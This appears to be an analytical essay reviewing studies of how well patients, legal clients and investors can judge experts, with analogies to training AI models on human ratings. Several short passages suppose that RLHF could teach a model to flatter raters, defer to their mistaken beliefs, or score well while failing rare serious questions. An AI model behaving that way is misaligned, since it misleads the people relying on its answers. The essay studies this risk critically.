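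| Deaths after heart surgery (Lu and Rui) | Yes | More deaths with low-rated surgeons |
| Credentials, screening and preventable admissions (Chen) | Partly | Better with high-rated doctors |
| Objective quality after ratings became public (Eyring) | Partly | Improved, along with time per patient |

Someone deciding whether to trust lay ratings can ask what the expert would do to raise them. If the easiest way is to do better work, the ratings will help even when clients can't judge the work itself. A model that asks the man which medicines he takes before it answers might please him and also be more likely to find the interaction, whereas sounding confident would only please him.

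### Undercover patients who say whether they would go back

The comparisons so far all involve real patients, whose illnesses differ. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of provider-patient communication skills*, avoided these differences by training 61 local people to act out the symptoms of diarrhea, tuberculosis or unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. These actors made 504 unannounced visits to rural clinics in 2015 and said after each one whether they would want to see the same doctor again.

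They would have gone back after 299 visits (59%), but doctors had given the correct treatment in only 200 (40%). Gao and colleagues don't report how the two groups overlap. But even if all 200 visits with correct treatment were among the 299, that leaves 99, about one in five of all visits, in which the patient would have gone back to a doctor who gave the wrong treatment.

The researchers also scored the communication in recordings of the visits on a scale from 0 to 24. Each extra point raised the odds that the patient would return by 23% and the odds of a correct diagnosis by 19%. The odds of correct treatment rose by 11%, just short of statistical significance.

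Doctors who explained more were more likely to satisfy the patient and to choose the right treatment, so explaining seems to contribute to both. Ending the visit well also made patients more willing to return, but it can't have improved the treatment, because the doctor had already chosen it by then.

Lack of knowledge explains only some of the wrong treatments. The doctors chose the correct treatment 64% of the time when the researchers gave them the same cases as a written test, compared with 40% in the clinic. The average visit lasted 3.2 minutes, so many of these doctors may have known how to treat the condition but not taken the time to identify it. A test of an expert's knowledge can therefore overestimate the service that clients get. Medical exam scores could likewise overestimate how well an AI model would serve patients.

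Undercover patients are more like the people who rate AI answers than real patients are, because they gave their opinion straight after the visit and had no illness to recover from. A real patient with untreated angina might have changed her mind a week later.

### When the patient is a doctor

Another way to estimate how much ignorance harms patients is to compare ordinary patients with patients who know medicine. The Swiss survey in which the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their families was designed to do this. *Revisiting the Most Informed Consumer of Surgical Services* (Domenighetti, Casabianca and colleagues, 1993) also covered lawyers. For some of the operations, the table shows the share of people who had ever had each one, adjusted for age and sex.

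| Operation | Doctors or their families | Lawyers or their families | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of tonsils | 21.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| Removal of appendix | 13.3% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Removal of womb | 10.0% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Hernia repair | 4.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Removal of gallbladder | 2.7% | 2.8% | 5.0% |

Appendix removal is the exception, probably because patients have little choice about surgery when the appendix is inflamed. If doctors themselves underwent the right amount of surgery, about a quarter of the general population's operations were unnecessary (0.327 / 1.327).

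The lawyers make this harder to believe. They have no medical training, yet across all seven operations they had only 5% more surgery than the doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surgeons may be more careful with people who might sue, educated patients may ask more questions, or prosperous people may need fewer operations. Domenighetti and colleagues doubt that disease rates differed much between the groups, but they adjusted only for age and sex. In support of their view, they mention that Swiss surgeons performed fewer hysterectomies after a campaign to inform the public about the operation.

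An American study some twenty years earlier had found the opposite. Doctors and other professionals in California had 25% to 30% more operations than the country as a whole. Domenighetti and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in method and to many Americans being unable to afford surgery. Being unable to pay keeps patients from having necessary operations as well as most unnecessary ones.

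Newer research is better at separating knowledge from money. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compared mothers in California who were doctors with similar mothers who weren't, and found that the doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean. Obstetricians' financial incentives strongly affected caesarean rates among the other mothers but had little effect among the doctors.

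Medical knowledge seems to help patients much less in getting the care that guidelines recommend. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) found that American doctors did at best slightly better than other patients. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found that Swedish doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines slightly less often than other people. They may have known when a guideline didn't suit them, or doctors may just be bad patients. If the first explanation is right, some of the missing care that Chang and colleagues counted against American doctors may not have mattered much.

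Together, these studies suggest that clients' ignorance harms them most when the expert gains from it. A patient who is also a doctor can refuse an operation that mainly benefits the surgeon. Her training helps less when her doctor simply forgets something, since that isn't directed at anyone, and it doesn't protect her from a mistake that she learned in medical school.

### Operations that worked no better than a pretense

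Some treatments have satisfied patients and convinced surgeons without doing what either group thought they did. In the 1950s, surgeons treated angina by tying off arteries in the chest, and many patients reported much less pain. Two small trials then compared the operation with only a cut in the skin. Patients who had only the cut improved about as much, and surgeons stopped doing the operation.

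Knee surgery is a more recent example. In a trial published in 2002, the surgeon Bruce Moseley and colleagues randomly assigned 180 patients with arthritic knees to one of two common keyhole procedures or to a sham operation, in which the surgeon made small cuts and pretended to do the rest. Over two years, the patients who had real surgery reported no less pain than those who had the sham, and their knees worked no better. In 2013 a Finnish team reported a similar trial of 146 patients with worn and torn knee cartilage. A year after the procedures, the surgery and sham groups had improved by similar amounts, and most patients in both said they would choose the same procedure again.

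These patients were right that their knees felt better but wrong about the cause. People tend to have surgery when the pain is at its worst, so many would have improved anyway, and believing in the operation probably helps a little by itself. Seeing the outcome therefore makes clients' ratings reliable only if they can also tell what would have happened without the expert.

The surgeons couldn't tell either, because they had watched hundreds of patients recover but had never seen the same patients go without the operation. A second surgeon would probably have agreed with the first, so an audit study that used surgeons as judges would have missed the mistake too. Only a comparison with untreated or sham-treated patients could expose it. If orthopedic surgeons had been the raters for an AI model trained in 2000, they would probably have taught it to recommend the operation.

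## Reading the evidence from clients of lawyers

An accident victim who accepts $30,000 for a broken leg has the same difficulty as the knee patients. She can't tell how much more a better lawyer would have won for her. Once she settles, no trial will determine what her claim was worth, and few people have had a similar claim to compare it with.

The result of a case depends on people other than the client's lawyer. A good lawyer can lose because a witness is unconvincing, and a bad one can do well because the insurer wants to close the file. Even lawyers find each other hard to judge. In the 1976 article *Evaluating the Competence of Lawyers*, Rosenthal notes that leading commercial firms watched their young lawyers for at least five years before deciding who was good enough to become a partner. Much legal work also has no winner or loser. A lawyer who talks a client out of a bad merger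 may have done excellent work, although no deal followed.

### What were 57 injury claims worth?

Rosenthal tried to find out what clients should have received. He interviewed a random sample of 60 Manhattan residents who had made injury claims and recovered at least $2,000. For each claim he prepared a fact sheet with most of what lawyers consider when they value a claim, such as the injury, the medical bills, the lost income and the name of the insurer. He gave the sheets to five experienced evaluators: two lawyers who represented injured people, two claims agents from insurance companies, and a lawyer who had worked for both sides. They put a dollar value on each claim, depending on whether it settled within a year of the accident, settled close to trial, or went to trial. They didn't learn what the client had received until they had finished.

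In 44 of 57 cases (77%), the client had received less than the average of the five values. If clients were equally likely to end up above or below that average, a result this lopsided would happen less than once in 10,000 tries.

But there are reasons not to expect an even split. Suppose four evaluators value a claim at $8,000 and the fifth at $18,000. The average is $10,000, so a client who received $9,000 counts as underpaid, even though four of the five evaluators thought the claim was worth less than that. Luck can have the same effect. If competent lawyers get $8,000 for such a claim four times in five and $18,000 the fifth time, 80% of their clients receive less than the average through no fault of the lawyers. The evaluators also didn't have to persuade an insurer to pay what they thought the claim was worth.

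On the other hand, two of the five panelists worked for insurers, so the panel wasn't made up entirely of injury lawyers who might be optimistic about what a claim was worth. Rosenthal also left out clients who recovered less than $2,000, which probably excluded some of the worst results. His figure is decent evidence that many of these clients could have done better, but it doesn't mean that 77% of them had bad lawyers.

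The valuations are more useful for comparing clients, because a panel that was too generous to everyone could still rank them roughly correctly. Rosenthal reports no consistent positive relationship between clients' satisfaction and the objective quality of the work. But with fewer than 60 clients, he could have missed a modest link.

A better way to find out what was attainable is to assign similar cases to different lawyers at random, as the Air Force Academy did with cadets and professors. Engstrom (2011), in *Sunlight and Settlement Mills*, cites a study by Abrams and Yoon of public defenders in Clark County, Nevada, where cases were assigned this way. Some defenders consistently got better results than their colleagues, and which lawyer a defendant got substantially affected his chance of a sentence and its length. A defendant saw only his own sentence, so he couldn't tell whether he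 had been assigned one of the better defenders.

### One service, four measures

In a large English study, *Contesting Professionalism*, Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003) compared clients' opinions with several other measures of the same service. They studied 143 organizations that gave free legal advice at public expense between 1997 and 1999. Most were firms of solicitors, the English lawyers who deal directly with clients. The other 43 were nonprofit agencies whose advisers mostly weren't lawyers. Both helped people with problems such as debt, housing, welfare benefits and employment.

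The researchers surveyed clients, collected the results of closed cases, and had seven experienced solicitors mark a sample of files on a five-point scale. They also sent undercover clients with invented problems.

| Measure | What it covered | Nonlawyers | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' opinions | 837 survey answers | 76% said excellent or very good | 70% said excellent or very good |
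| Review of files | 718 files | 41% better than basic competence | 24% better than basic competence |
| Outcomes | 82,705 closed cases | More gains for clients | Fewer gains for clients |
| Undercover clients | 40 visits | More doubts about the advice | Fewer doubts about the advice |

The first three measures favored the nonlawyers. After allowing for differences between cases, Moorhead and colleagues estimated that solicitors were about a quarter as likely as nonlawyers to win money for a client in a benefits dispute, and about half as likely in an employment dispute. So clients at least did not favor solicitors because of their professional title.

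This is only mild support for trusting clients, because the study ranked just two groups. Three unrelated measures would put the same group first one time in four by chance. Only 28% of clients returned a usable survey, and their preference for nonlawyers was of borderline statistical significance after the researchers allowed for other influences. For the other measures, advisers reported their own outcomes, and reviewers could see who had produced each file. But the reviewers were all solicitors, so any bias would more likely have helped the solicitors.

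Clients also saw a much smaller difference than the reviewers did. The reviewers marked 25% of the files in each group as below basic competence, but only 8% of the nonlawyers' clients and 13% of the solicitors' clients called the service poor or very poor. Including clients who called it fair raises the figures to 24% and 29%, close to the reviewers' 25%. But Moorhead and colleagues don't report whether the clients who gave low ratings were the ones whose files the reviewers marked down.

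The undercover visits gave the opposite result, but there were only 40 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An undercover client also had only a first interview, which at a nonprofit agency was often with a volunteer, while the files mostly contained the work of paid specialists, so both measures could be right about different people. Similarly, someone who tests an AI model on its first reply could reach a different verdict from someone who reads the finished work.

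How the government paid for the advice also mattered. The researchers randomly assigned solicitors' firms to three payment schemes, and firms that received a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases did the worst work. Moorhead and colleagues suspect that quality would fall if lawyers had to compete on price, because clients can compare prices but not advice.

### Settling claims in bulk

Some American injury firms, which Engstrom calls "settlement mills", have gone much further in handling cases quickly. They advertise heavily on television, take large numbers of mostly small claims from car accidents, and rarely sue. One Louisiana firm reportedly settled about 30,000 claims in fifteen years. Several lawyers from such firms told Engstrom they spent two to eight hours on a typical case, though others spent longer.

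She concludes that these firms serve people with minor injuries reasonably well. Someone with a sprained neck gets a predictable payment fairly soon, and might not have found another lawyer willing to take such a small claim. People with serious injuries do worse, partly because insurers know the firm won't go to trial and so have less reason to make a good offer. One lawyer thought some cases he knew of had settled for $10,000 to $20,000 less as a result. A local newspaper reported that a client of a California firm accepted $85,000 for a claim that a judge later valued at about a million dollars.

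The usual fee gives firms an incentive to settle serious claims too early. Suppose a firm keeps a third of whatever the client recovers. It can settle a claim today for $30,000 after five hours of work, or for $60,000 after another 60 hours. Holding out would bring the client another $20,000 and the firm another $10,000. But in those 60 hours the firm could settle twelve sprained-neck claims for $6,000 each and earn $24,000 in fees. The firm therefore earns more by settling the serious claim too early, and the client, who receives $20,000 within weeks, sees no sign that holding out would have brought another $20,000.

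Clients probably like these firms. Engstrom expects most of those with minor injuries to be quite satisfied, but she didn't survey clients. Her evidence comes from court and disciplinary records and from interviews with lawyers and staff. A former lawyer told her that everybody at the firm saw the work as formulaic, while the client "actually thought of themselves as an individual." She warns that the people she interviewed weren't a random sample and may have misremembered.

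Even an accurate survey of clients could make such a firm look excellent. The head of one San Diego firm estimated that 5% of its cases were worth more than $30,000. If the clients in those cases were all furious and the rest were happy, the firm would still have a 95% approval rating. If most users ask an AI model easy questions, its average rating can also stay high while it fails the few who ask about something serious.

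### Why the courts seldom catch a poor settlement

A client who suspects a bad settlement can sue her lawyer for malpractice. She has to show that the lawyer's work fell below the profession's ordinary standard and that this cost her money. To prove the second part, she usually has to show that the original case would have gone better with a competent lawyer. Lawyers call this the "case within a case", because a court may have to decide what should have happened in a lawsuit that never reached trial.

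This is especially hard after a settlement. If the client says her lawyer should have held out for more, she needs evidence that the insurer would have paid it, and the insurer has no reason to admit that. If she says he should have gone to trial, she has to persuade a court that she would probably have won. Suppose she had a 40% chance of winning $100,000 and her lawyer settled for $5,000. A competent lawyer might have got her far more, since the insurer faced a 40% chance of losing $100,000. But she can't show that she would probably have won at trial, because her chance of winning was below 50%.

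A client may lose a malpractice suit even when the lawyer's mistake was flagrant. In *Rogers v. Zanetti* (2017), a lawyer never told his client, an investor, about an offer to settle a lawsuit for $450,000 and control of a company. The investor lost at trial and sued the lawyer. The Texas Supreme Court ruled against the investor because he testified that he would have tried to settle, but not that he would have accepted that offer, and there was no evidence that the other side would have taken a different one.

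Courts recognize some mistakes much more easily than others. Rosenthal reported in 1976 that nearly all the lawyers whom courts had found negligent had left out something important, such as filing a claim before the legal deadline, rather than done something badly. Patients tend to miss their doctors' omissions, but a missed deadline is unusually easy to prove because the date is on the calendar. It is harder to prove that $30,000 was too little for a broken leg, because there is no similar record to check.

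Many clients never get to court. Engstrom points out that malpractice lawyers also work for a share of the winnings, so they have little reason to take cases over small losses. She cites a 1992 estimate that a claim is worth bringing only if it is open-and-shut or involves a large sum, which in many places meant more than $250,000. According to another study she cites, 78% of malpractice claims against lawyers ended without payment. Some of those claims were no doubt groundless, but a lack of lawsuits or payments doesn't show that settlements are usually fair.

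### What clients of lawyers can judge

Clients are good at noticing delay. Rosenthal describes a study of a legal service in East Harlem, where young lawyers from commercial firms helped poor people for free. The researchers interviewed 150 clients, the supervisors reviewed the files of 2,000 cases, and 137 of the lawyers assessed themselves. Clients, supervisors and lawyers all named slow and inefficient work as the most common failing.

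Rosenthal thinks people without legal training can also judge whether a lawyer is consistent, responsive, easy to reach and clear. They can certainly tell whether she treats them with respect. These things matter in their own right, and a lawyer who never answers letters may also miss deadlines. But a client can't usually tell whether the advice was correct, whether a contract lacks an important clause, or whether another lawyer would have got a better price.

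Clients judge the work they can't see by the parts that are visible to them. For *He did everything he possibly could for me…* (2012), Melville, Stephen and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had brought medical negligence claims through one English firm, and compared their accounts with the firm's files. Clients took the amount of paperwork as proof of hard work, and one man proudly described a pile four feet high. Yet about a third of the clients seemed to know little about how their solicitor had investigated the claim, and some weren't sure whether she had obtained their medical records.

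Fourteen of the 30 had dropped their claims on their solicitor's advice. Most still believed they had a good case, yet very few blamed the solicitor, and nearly all blamed the independent medical expert. Melville and colleagues see this as a sign that lawyers are good at deflecting dissatisfaction onto others. The blame may also have been fair, since whether a claim could continue did depend on the expert's report. But the clients had no way to know whether a different solicitor would have chosen a better expert or asked better questions. The firm also helped select the clients and was reluctant to let the researchers contact some of the unhappy ones, so the sample probably makes solicitors look more popular than they were.

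All this evidence is older and thinner than the evidence on doctors. Rosenthal's valuations are half a century old, and the English study used data from the 1990s. Researchers rarely have anything like a screening guideline to check lawyers' work against, and confidentiality makes lawyers' files hard to study. *Consumers' Experiences of Legal Services* (Grant, 2021), a review for the legal regulator in Victoria, Australia, found little research and large gaps. Grant could assemble a body of Australian evidence only on personal injury, family law and small business. She explains that private firms control access to their clients and have little incentive to help researchers. In one survey she cites, 78% of Australians who had used a lawyer in the previous five years were satisfied, but the survey didn't check the lawyers' work.

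## Reading the evidence from clients of financial advisers

In 2012 Australia's financial regulator recruited consumers to report on meetings with financial advisers, and had the advice rated as well. Over 80% of the consumers trusted the adviser they met, but only 5% received good advice, according to *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2014). Even if everyone who got good advice trusted the adviser, at least three in four consumers trusted an adviser whose advice was less than good, though not necessarily harmful.

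### A one-point fee and 20 years of luck

A client can't easily judge an adviser by how her money grows, because markets move so much that people often lose money with good advice and make money with bad advice.

Suppose she has $100,000 to invest for 20 years in funds that would earn 6% a year on average, but her adviser puts her in similar funds that charge one percentage point more. Her return falls to 5%, so she ends up with about $265,000 instead of about $321,000. The extra fee costs her about $55,000, or 17% of what she could have had.

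But she won't earn exactly 5%. If returns typically vary by 15 percentage points from year to year, her average return over 20 years will typically differ from 5% by about 15/√20, or 3.4 points, by chance alone, which is more than three times the fee. She has about a two-in-three chance of finishing with between $140,000 and $500,000, so neither $265,000 nor $321,000 would seem unusual to her.

How long would she have to wait before the fee stood out? If s is the yearly variation due to chance and f is the fee, the usual 95% standard gives

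years needed = (1.96 × s / f)²

The answer depends on what she compares her returns with:

| Comparison | Yearly variation due to chance | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| The 6% she expected | 15 points | 864 |
| A market index that her funds follow loosely | 4 points | 61 |
| A cheaper fund with nearly the same investments | 0.5 points | 1 |

A client who knows about the cheaper fund hardly needs to wait a year, because she can compare the two fees before she invests, usually from the documents. But she doesn't see how the portfolio she never held would have performed, just as the accident victim doesn't see the settlement that a better lawyer would have won.

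### Undercover clients with known portfolios

Researchers can supply the missing comparison by choosing the client's portfolio themselves. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) gave trained undercover clients different portfolios and sent them to advisers. Some had chased returns by buying whatever had gone up lately, a habit that benefits advisers. Others held index funds with very low fees or a lot of one company's stock, and an adviser earns more by replacing either.

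Advisers encouraged the clients who chased returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments, even when the client already had a well-diversified portfolio with low fees. This last result is the most telling because that portfolio didn't need fixing, whereas replacing a large holding of company stock with an expensive fund at least reduces the client's risk.

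The undercover clients knew that much of the advice was biased. Yet Agnew and colleagues report that a large majority of those surveyed said they would use the advisers they had met.

An audit of investment advice needs a standard for good advice, and experts disagree about that too. In a 2011 study for the European Commission, undercover clients made 1,200 visits in 27 countries, and the study classed almost 60% of the advice as unsuitable. But as Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) point out in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, the study counted a recommendation to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, while standard theory holds that most people's savings should include some shares. They avoided this problem in their own audits by choosing a market where one product is plainly worse than another.

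### Life insurance in India

Term insurance pays out only if the client dies within a set period. Whole life insurance combines this cover with savings and costs far more. Anagol and colleagues analyze a whole life policy from a large private insurer. A 35-year-old man pays 15,140 rupees a year for ten years. If he dies, his family gets a little over 200,000 rupees. If he lives, he gets 137,782 rupees, less than he paid in.

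He could instead buy term insurance for 3,409 rupees a year and put the other 11,731 into government savings certificates at 8%. His family would then get more than 2 million rupees if he died, and he would have 169,942 rupees if he didn't. But agents told clients that term premiums were wasted if they survived.

Some people do have a reason to buy the expensive policy, since the penalty for missing a payment may force them to save. The undercover clients who were supposed to need term insurance therefore said they wanted to cover the risk of an early death at an affordable cost. One agent asked whether the client was planning to kill himself. Only 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone to these clients, and 74% recommended whole life alone.

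The researchers also varied what clients said they had heard. Clients who said they had heard that term insurance was good were 10 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation that included it. Needing term insurance raised the chance by only slightly more, 12 points. Agents deferred to clients' mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have led to a higher commission. Contradicting a customer may lose the sale, and with it the whole commission. RLHF creates a similar incentive if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

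Knowledge gave clients only limited protection. In another of the experiments, some clients said they had shopped around and were familiar with the main types of policy, while others said they didn't understand insurance very well. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations to the informed clients, a difference of borderline significance, but no more likely to recommend it alone. They mostly added a cheap term policy to the expensive one, so an informed client would have been better insured but would still have bought the product she didn't need.

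After the experiments, the researchers offered three of the undercover clients a bonus toward their own life insurance, and all three chose a term policy. By then they had been through the researchers' training and heard many sales pitches, so they were better prepared than most customers will ever be.

### Trust earned on easy questions

Clients can judge some financial advice well. Most people can work out that they should pay off high-interest debt before saving. So a client may reasonably test an adviser on questions she understands and then rely on him for the ones she doesn't.

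Agnew and colleagues tested how this can go wrong. They showed 1,274 people videos of two advisers, played by actors, who gave opposite recommendations, one right and one wrong, on four topics: paying off debt, spreading investments, choosing an index fund by its fees, and combining retirement accounts. Participants chose whose advice to follow on each topic, and each correct choice earned an entry in a prize draw. They saw the same two advisers throughout, but the researchers varied the order of the topics and which adviser was right at each point.

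*First Impressions Matter*, the version published in 2018, reports that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad. An adviser could manipulate clients' opinions of him by choosing which topics came first and when to give the bad advice, and the difficulty of the topics also mattered. Participants also used professional credentials to guide their choices.

A simple calculation shows why the trick works. Suppose a client thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good adviser always gets easy questions right while a bad one does so half the time. After three right answers, she should put the chance that he is good at 8 in 9. But if bad advisers also always get easy questions right, those answers are no evidence, and the chance is still 1 in 2.

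The problem gets worse if she interprets unclear evidence in the light of what she already believes. Suppose he now gives wrong advice on a hard question, and she counts it as right because she trusts him. The bad advice then increases her trust, raising her estimate to 16 in 17. In a follow-up, Agnew and colleagues found that the choices of almost two-thirds of participants fitted a model of this general kind.

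Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, told UNSW BusinessThink in *Financial advice* that the experiment shows that such manipulation is possible, not that it happens. Judging people by their answers to easy questions is also reasonable, and it works well when the hard answers depend on the same skill. People often test an AI model with a few questions they know the answers to before asking about something they can't check, and it would be strange to advise them not to. But a model may get familiar questions right because so many people have written about them, in which case its right answers are little evidence that it can advise well on an unusual pension.

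### Advisers who take their own advice

So far, advisers seem to be exploiting their clients, since they recommend what pays them. But an adviser who knows that a fund is a bad buy should keep his own savings out of it. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, checked whether advisers do this, using the records of Canadian advisers and their clients. The investment research site CXO Advisory, summarizing a 2017 draft of the paper in *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, reports a sample of 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013.

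The advisers typically invested their own money as they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased returns, bought expensive managed funds and diversified too little. Linnainmaa and colleagues put the advisers' net returns at −3% a year, similar to their clients'. CXO Advisory reports that advisers did slightly worse than their clients before fees, once the researchers allowed for market movements.

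Most of the advisers probably believed what they told clients. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that they kept making the same choices after they left the industry, when they had no clients left to persuade. That is hard to explain if they bought these funds only as a sales tactic, so that they could truthfully tell clients they owned them too.

An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), gives more weight to exploitation, reporting that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Even in that draft, differences in advisers' beliefs explained most of the variation in what they earned from clients. The Indian agents may also have been sincere. Their official study guide taught that nothing else could replicate whole life insurance, and Anagol and colleagues don't know how many agents had learned that this was wrong.

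An adviser who believes his own bad advice is harder to catch than a dishonest one. If a client suspects a conflict of interest and asks what he owns, he can honestly say that he holds the same investments, which will reassure her. He gives the same bad advice to experts and beginners, so researchers who send him one of each won't see a difference in what he recommends. A colleague with the same training will probably confirm what he said. His own returns are as noisy as hers and subject to the same fee arithmetic, so he doesn't learn from experience either.

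Removing a conflict of interest doesn't correct an adviser's mistaken beliefs. If the law banned commissions, an adviser who thinks that expensive managers beat the market would still recommend them when paid a flat fee. Changing his advice would take better evidence or a rule about what he may recommend. Commissions can still do harm, though, by tempting advisers who know better.

Commissions may also influence what advisers believe. A firm that earns more from expensive funds has a reason to hire people who admire those funds and to train its other advisers to admire them too, and it can do this without employing anyone who lies. If we judge exploitation by what the mistake earns, as with AI models, such a firm exploits its clients through advisers who are sincerely wrong. This is closer to what can happen in RLHF than the crooked mechanic is, because both the firm and RLHF can reward profitable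 mistakes and so produce an expert who doesn't intend to deceive.

### Is costly advice better than none?

A defender of advisers could say that all these studies use the wrong comparison. Many people are too nervous to invest at all, so their alternative to an expensive fund may be a savings account. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) built a model on this idea in *Money Doctors*. In the model, trusting a manager makes an investment feel less risky, so managers can charge more than their costs even when they compete. On average, their clients do worse than the market after fees but still prefer this to investing alone.

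Suppose an anxious client would otherwise leave $100,000 in a savings account at 1%. An adviser persuades her to buy funds that earn 6% and cost 2% in fees.

| What she does for 20 years | Average return after fees | Final amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the savings account | 1% | $122,000 |
| Follows the adviser | 4% | $219,000 |
| Buys the same investments without the fees | 6% | $321,000 |

The adviser has cost her $102,000 or made her $97,000, depending on what she would have done without him. If she would have left her money in the savings account, she is right to be grateful, and a high rating from her isn't a mistake.

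Some experimental evidence supports the role of trust. In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos had people play a game in which one player chooses how much money to return to another. Participants then decided how much risk to take with different managers, and they took substantially more with managers who had returned more money, even when those managers charged more. But returning money in a game is weak evidence of skill at investing.

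The defense fits some of the audits badly. The undercover clients in India had already decided to buy life insurance, and the American client with the index funds was already investing cheaply, so they didn't need an adviser to give them courage. An adviser who moves the American client into a more expensive fund can't justify the fee by saying that the client would otherwise have stayed out of the market. Trust also has a drawback in the model itself, because managers pander to clients' mistaken beliefs. Gennaioli and colleagues add in the 2012 version that managers don't correct these beliefs.

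### What ends up on an adviser's record

Some advisers' failures become known. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of American advisers have a record of misconduct, rising to more than 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record are repeat offenders, and a 2016 draft by Egan and colleagues estimates that previous offenders are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Checking an adviser's record is therefore useful even to a client who can't judge the advice.

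About half of financial advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those find another job in financial services. So of every 100 advisers who commit misconduct, roughly 72 stay in the industry, 50 in their old jobs and 22 in new ones. Some firms seem to specialize in hiring such advisers and serving clients who don't check their advisers' records, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed clients.

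Egan and colleagues report that misconduct is concentrated at firms that serve ordinary customers, and in counties with low education, many elderly people and high incomes. That is roughly where we expect to find people who have money but can't easily judge what happens to it. The true pattern could be even more uneven, because records depend on somebody noticing the misconduct. A retired client with little education may be the least likely to notice, while a rich client has more reason to pursue a complaint.

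The 7% figure doesn't measure how many advisers give bad advice. An adviser who forges a signature or sells a widow a very risky investment may well get a record, but one who puts all his clients in funds that charge a percentage point too much, and holds the same funds himself, can go his whole career without one.

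## Choosing safeguards for clients who cannot judge the work

A public record of misconduct doesn't protect clients from an adviser whose mistakes nobody reports. Clients could instead rely on a guarantee, an itemized bill, the expert's reputation, competing experts or a second opinion, but each of these helps with only some failures.

### One safeguard that worked and one that didn't

The worked example of the expert and her client takes its numbers from a 2011 experiment that tested safeguards. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play 16 rounds in groups of four experts and four clients. They switched four safeguards on or off in every combination, which made 16 kinds of market. Liability ruled out undertreatment, and verifiability ruled out overcharging. With *reputation*, clients could recognize experts they had dealt with before, and with *competition*, they could compare four experts'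 prices and choose an expert.

In theory, a market with no safeguards should collapse. Clients would expect to get the small service at the price of the large one. The small service would solve their problem half the time, so it would be worth 5 on average. Since they could have 1.6 by staying away, and prices were whole numbers, they would pay at most 3. An expert who charged 3 would earn only 1, so she would stay away too. The theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough to prevent the collapse.

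The table shows what happened without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

| Safeguard | Chances to trade that clients took | Efficiency | Major problems left unsolved | Client's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | None | 2.12 |
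| Both | 82% | 81% | None | 2.37 |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability made no significant difference. Clients in markets without liability would have earned more by staying out of the market.

Experts posted prices that earn the same profit on both services only about 4% of the time, even though verifiability was supposed to lead them to do so. Equal profits would have removed the temptation to recommend the wrong service. Experts most often charged 6 for the small service and 8 for the large one. These prices look fair, since expert and client would each get 3 on average if the expert were honest, but they tempt her to undertreat because she earns 4 from the small service and only 2 from the large one.

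Even when experts posted prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment, they overtreated 40% of the clients with minor problems. Envy may explain this, as some experts seem to have preferred that the client end up with no more than they did. At prices of 4 and 8, an expert who treats a minor problem honestly earns 2, while her client ends up with 6. If she overtreats him, she still earns 2, but he ends up with 2 as well.

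Others were better than the theory assumed. With no safeguards, 27% of experts gave every client the right service in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have paid more. With verifiability, 16% did. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in a follow-up test, fewer than a quarter of experts behaved as the standard theory assumes, while the rest were either selfish in other ways or also cared how much the client earned. They suggest clients should worry more about an expert's attitude toward them and less about training alone. Even Harold Shipman's patients would have said his attitude was excellent, so this advice is hard to follow.

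### Why liability is weaker outside the laboratory

The experiment enforced its liability rule perfectly because the computer removed the option to undertreat. Real clients have to prove that the expert failed them. A patient can feel that his back still hurts, but he can't easily prove it to a court. Treatments also sometimes fail through bad luck or because the patient didn't follow instructions. A repaired car may break down again for an unrelated reason, and a long guarantee may encourage its owner to drive it carelessly. A legal right can be of little use to a client who has to prove a "case within a case" against her lawyer.

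Liability also did well partly because undertreatment was the expensive failure in this experiment. Overtreatment affected only 2% to 6% of clients with minor problems. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons why it is a much bigger problem in medicine. Somebody other than the doctor usually sets the prices, which may make the larger treatment more profitable. Insurance pays the bill. Doctors who are unsure of the diagnosis also have a good reason to overtreat, because patients can sue them for undertreatment.

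Liability did not stop overcharging either. Experts still billed 75% of clients with minor problems for the large service when they had provided the small one. Overcharging hardly affects efficiency, but the client pays more.

### Reputation

An expert who wants clients to come back has a reason to treat them well, provided that they can tell whether she did. In the 2011 experiment, clients reacted strongly to the failures they could see. In markets without liability, they traded in the next round 57% of the time if the expert had solved their problem, but only 32% if she had undertreated them.

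Yet letting clients recognize individual experts achieved little. In markets with no other safeguard, clients took 63% of their chances to trade, up from 45%, and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. But undertreatment didn't fall, so clients were no better off for trusting experts more. Dulleck and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which buyers always discovered bad quality. Reputation worked much better there, perhaps because a good reputation is worth more when sellers can't fake it.

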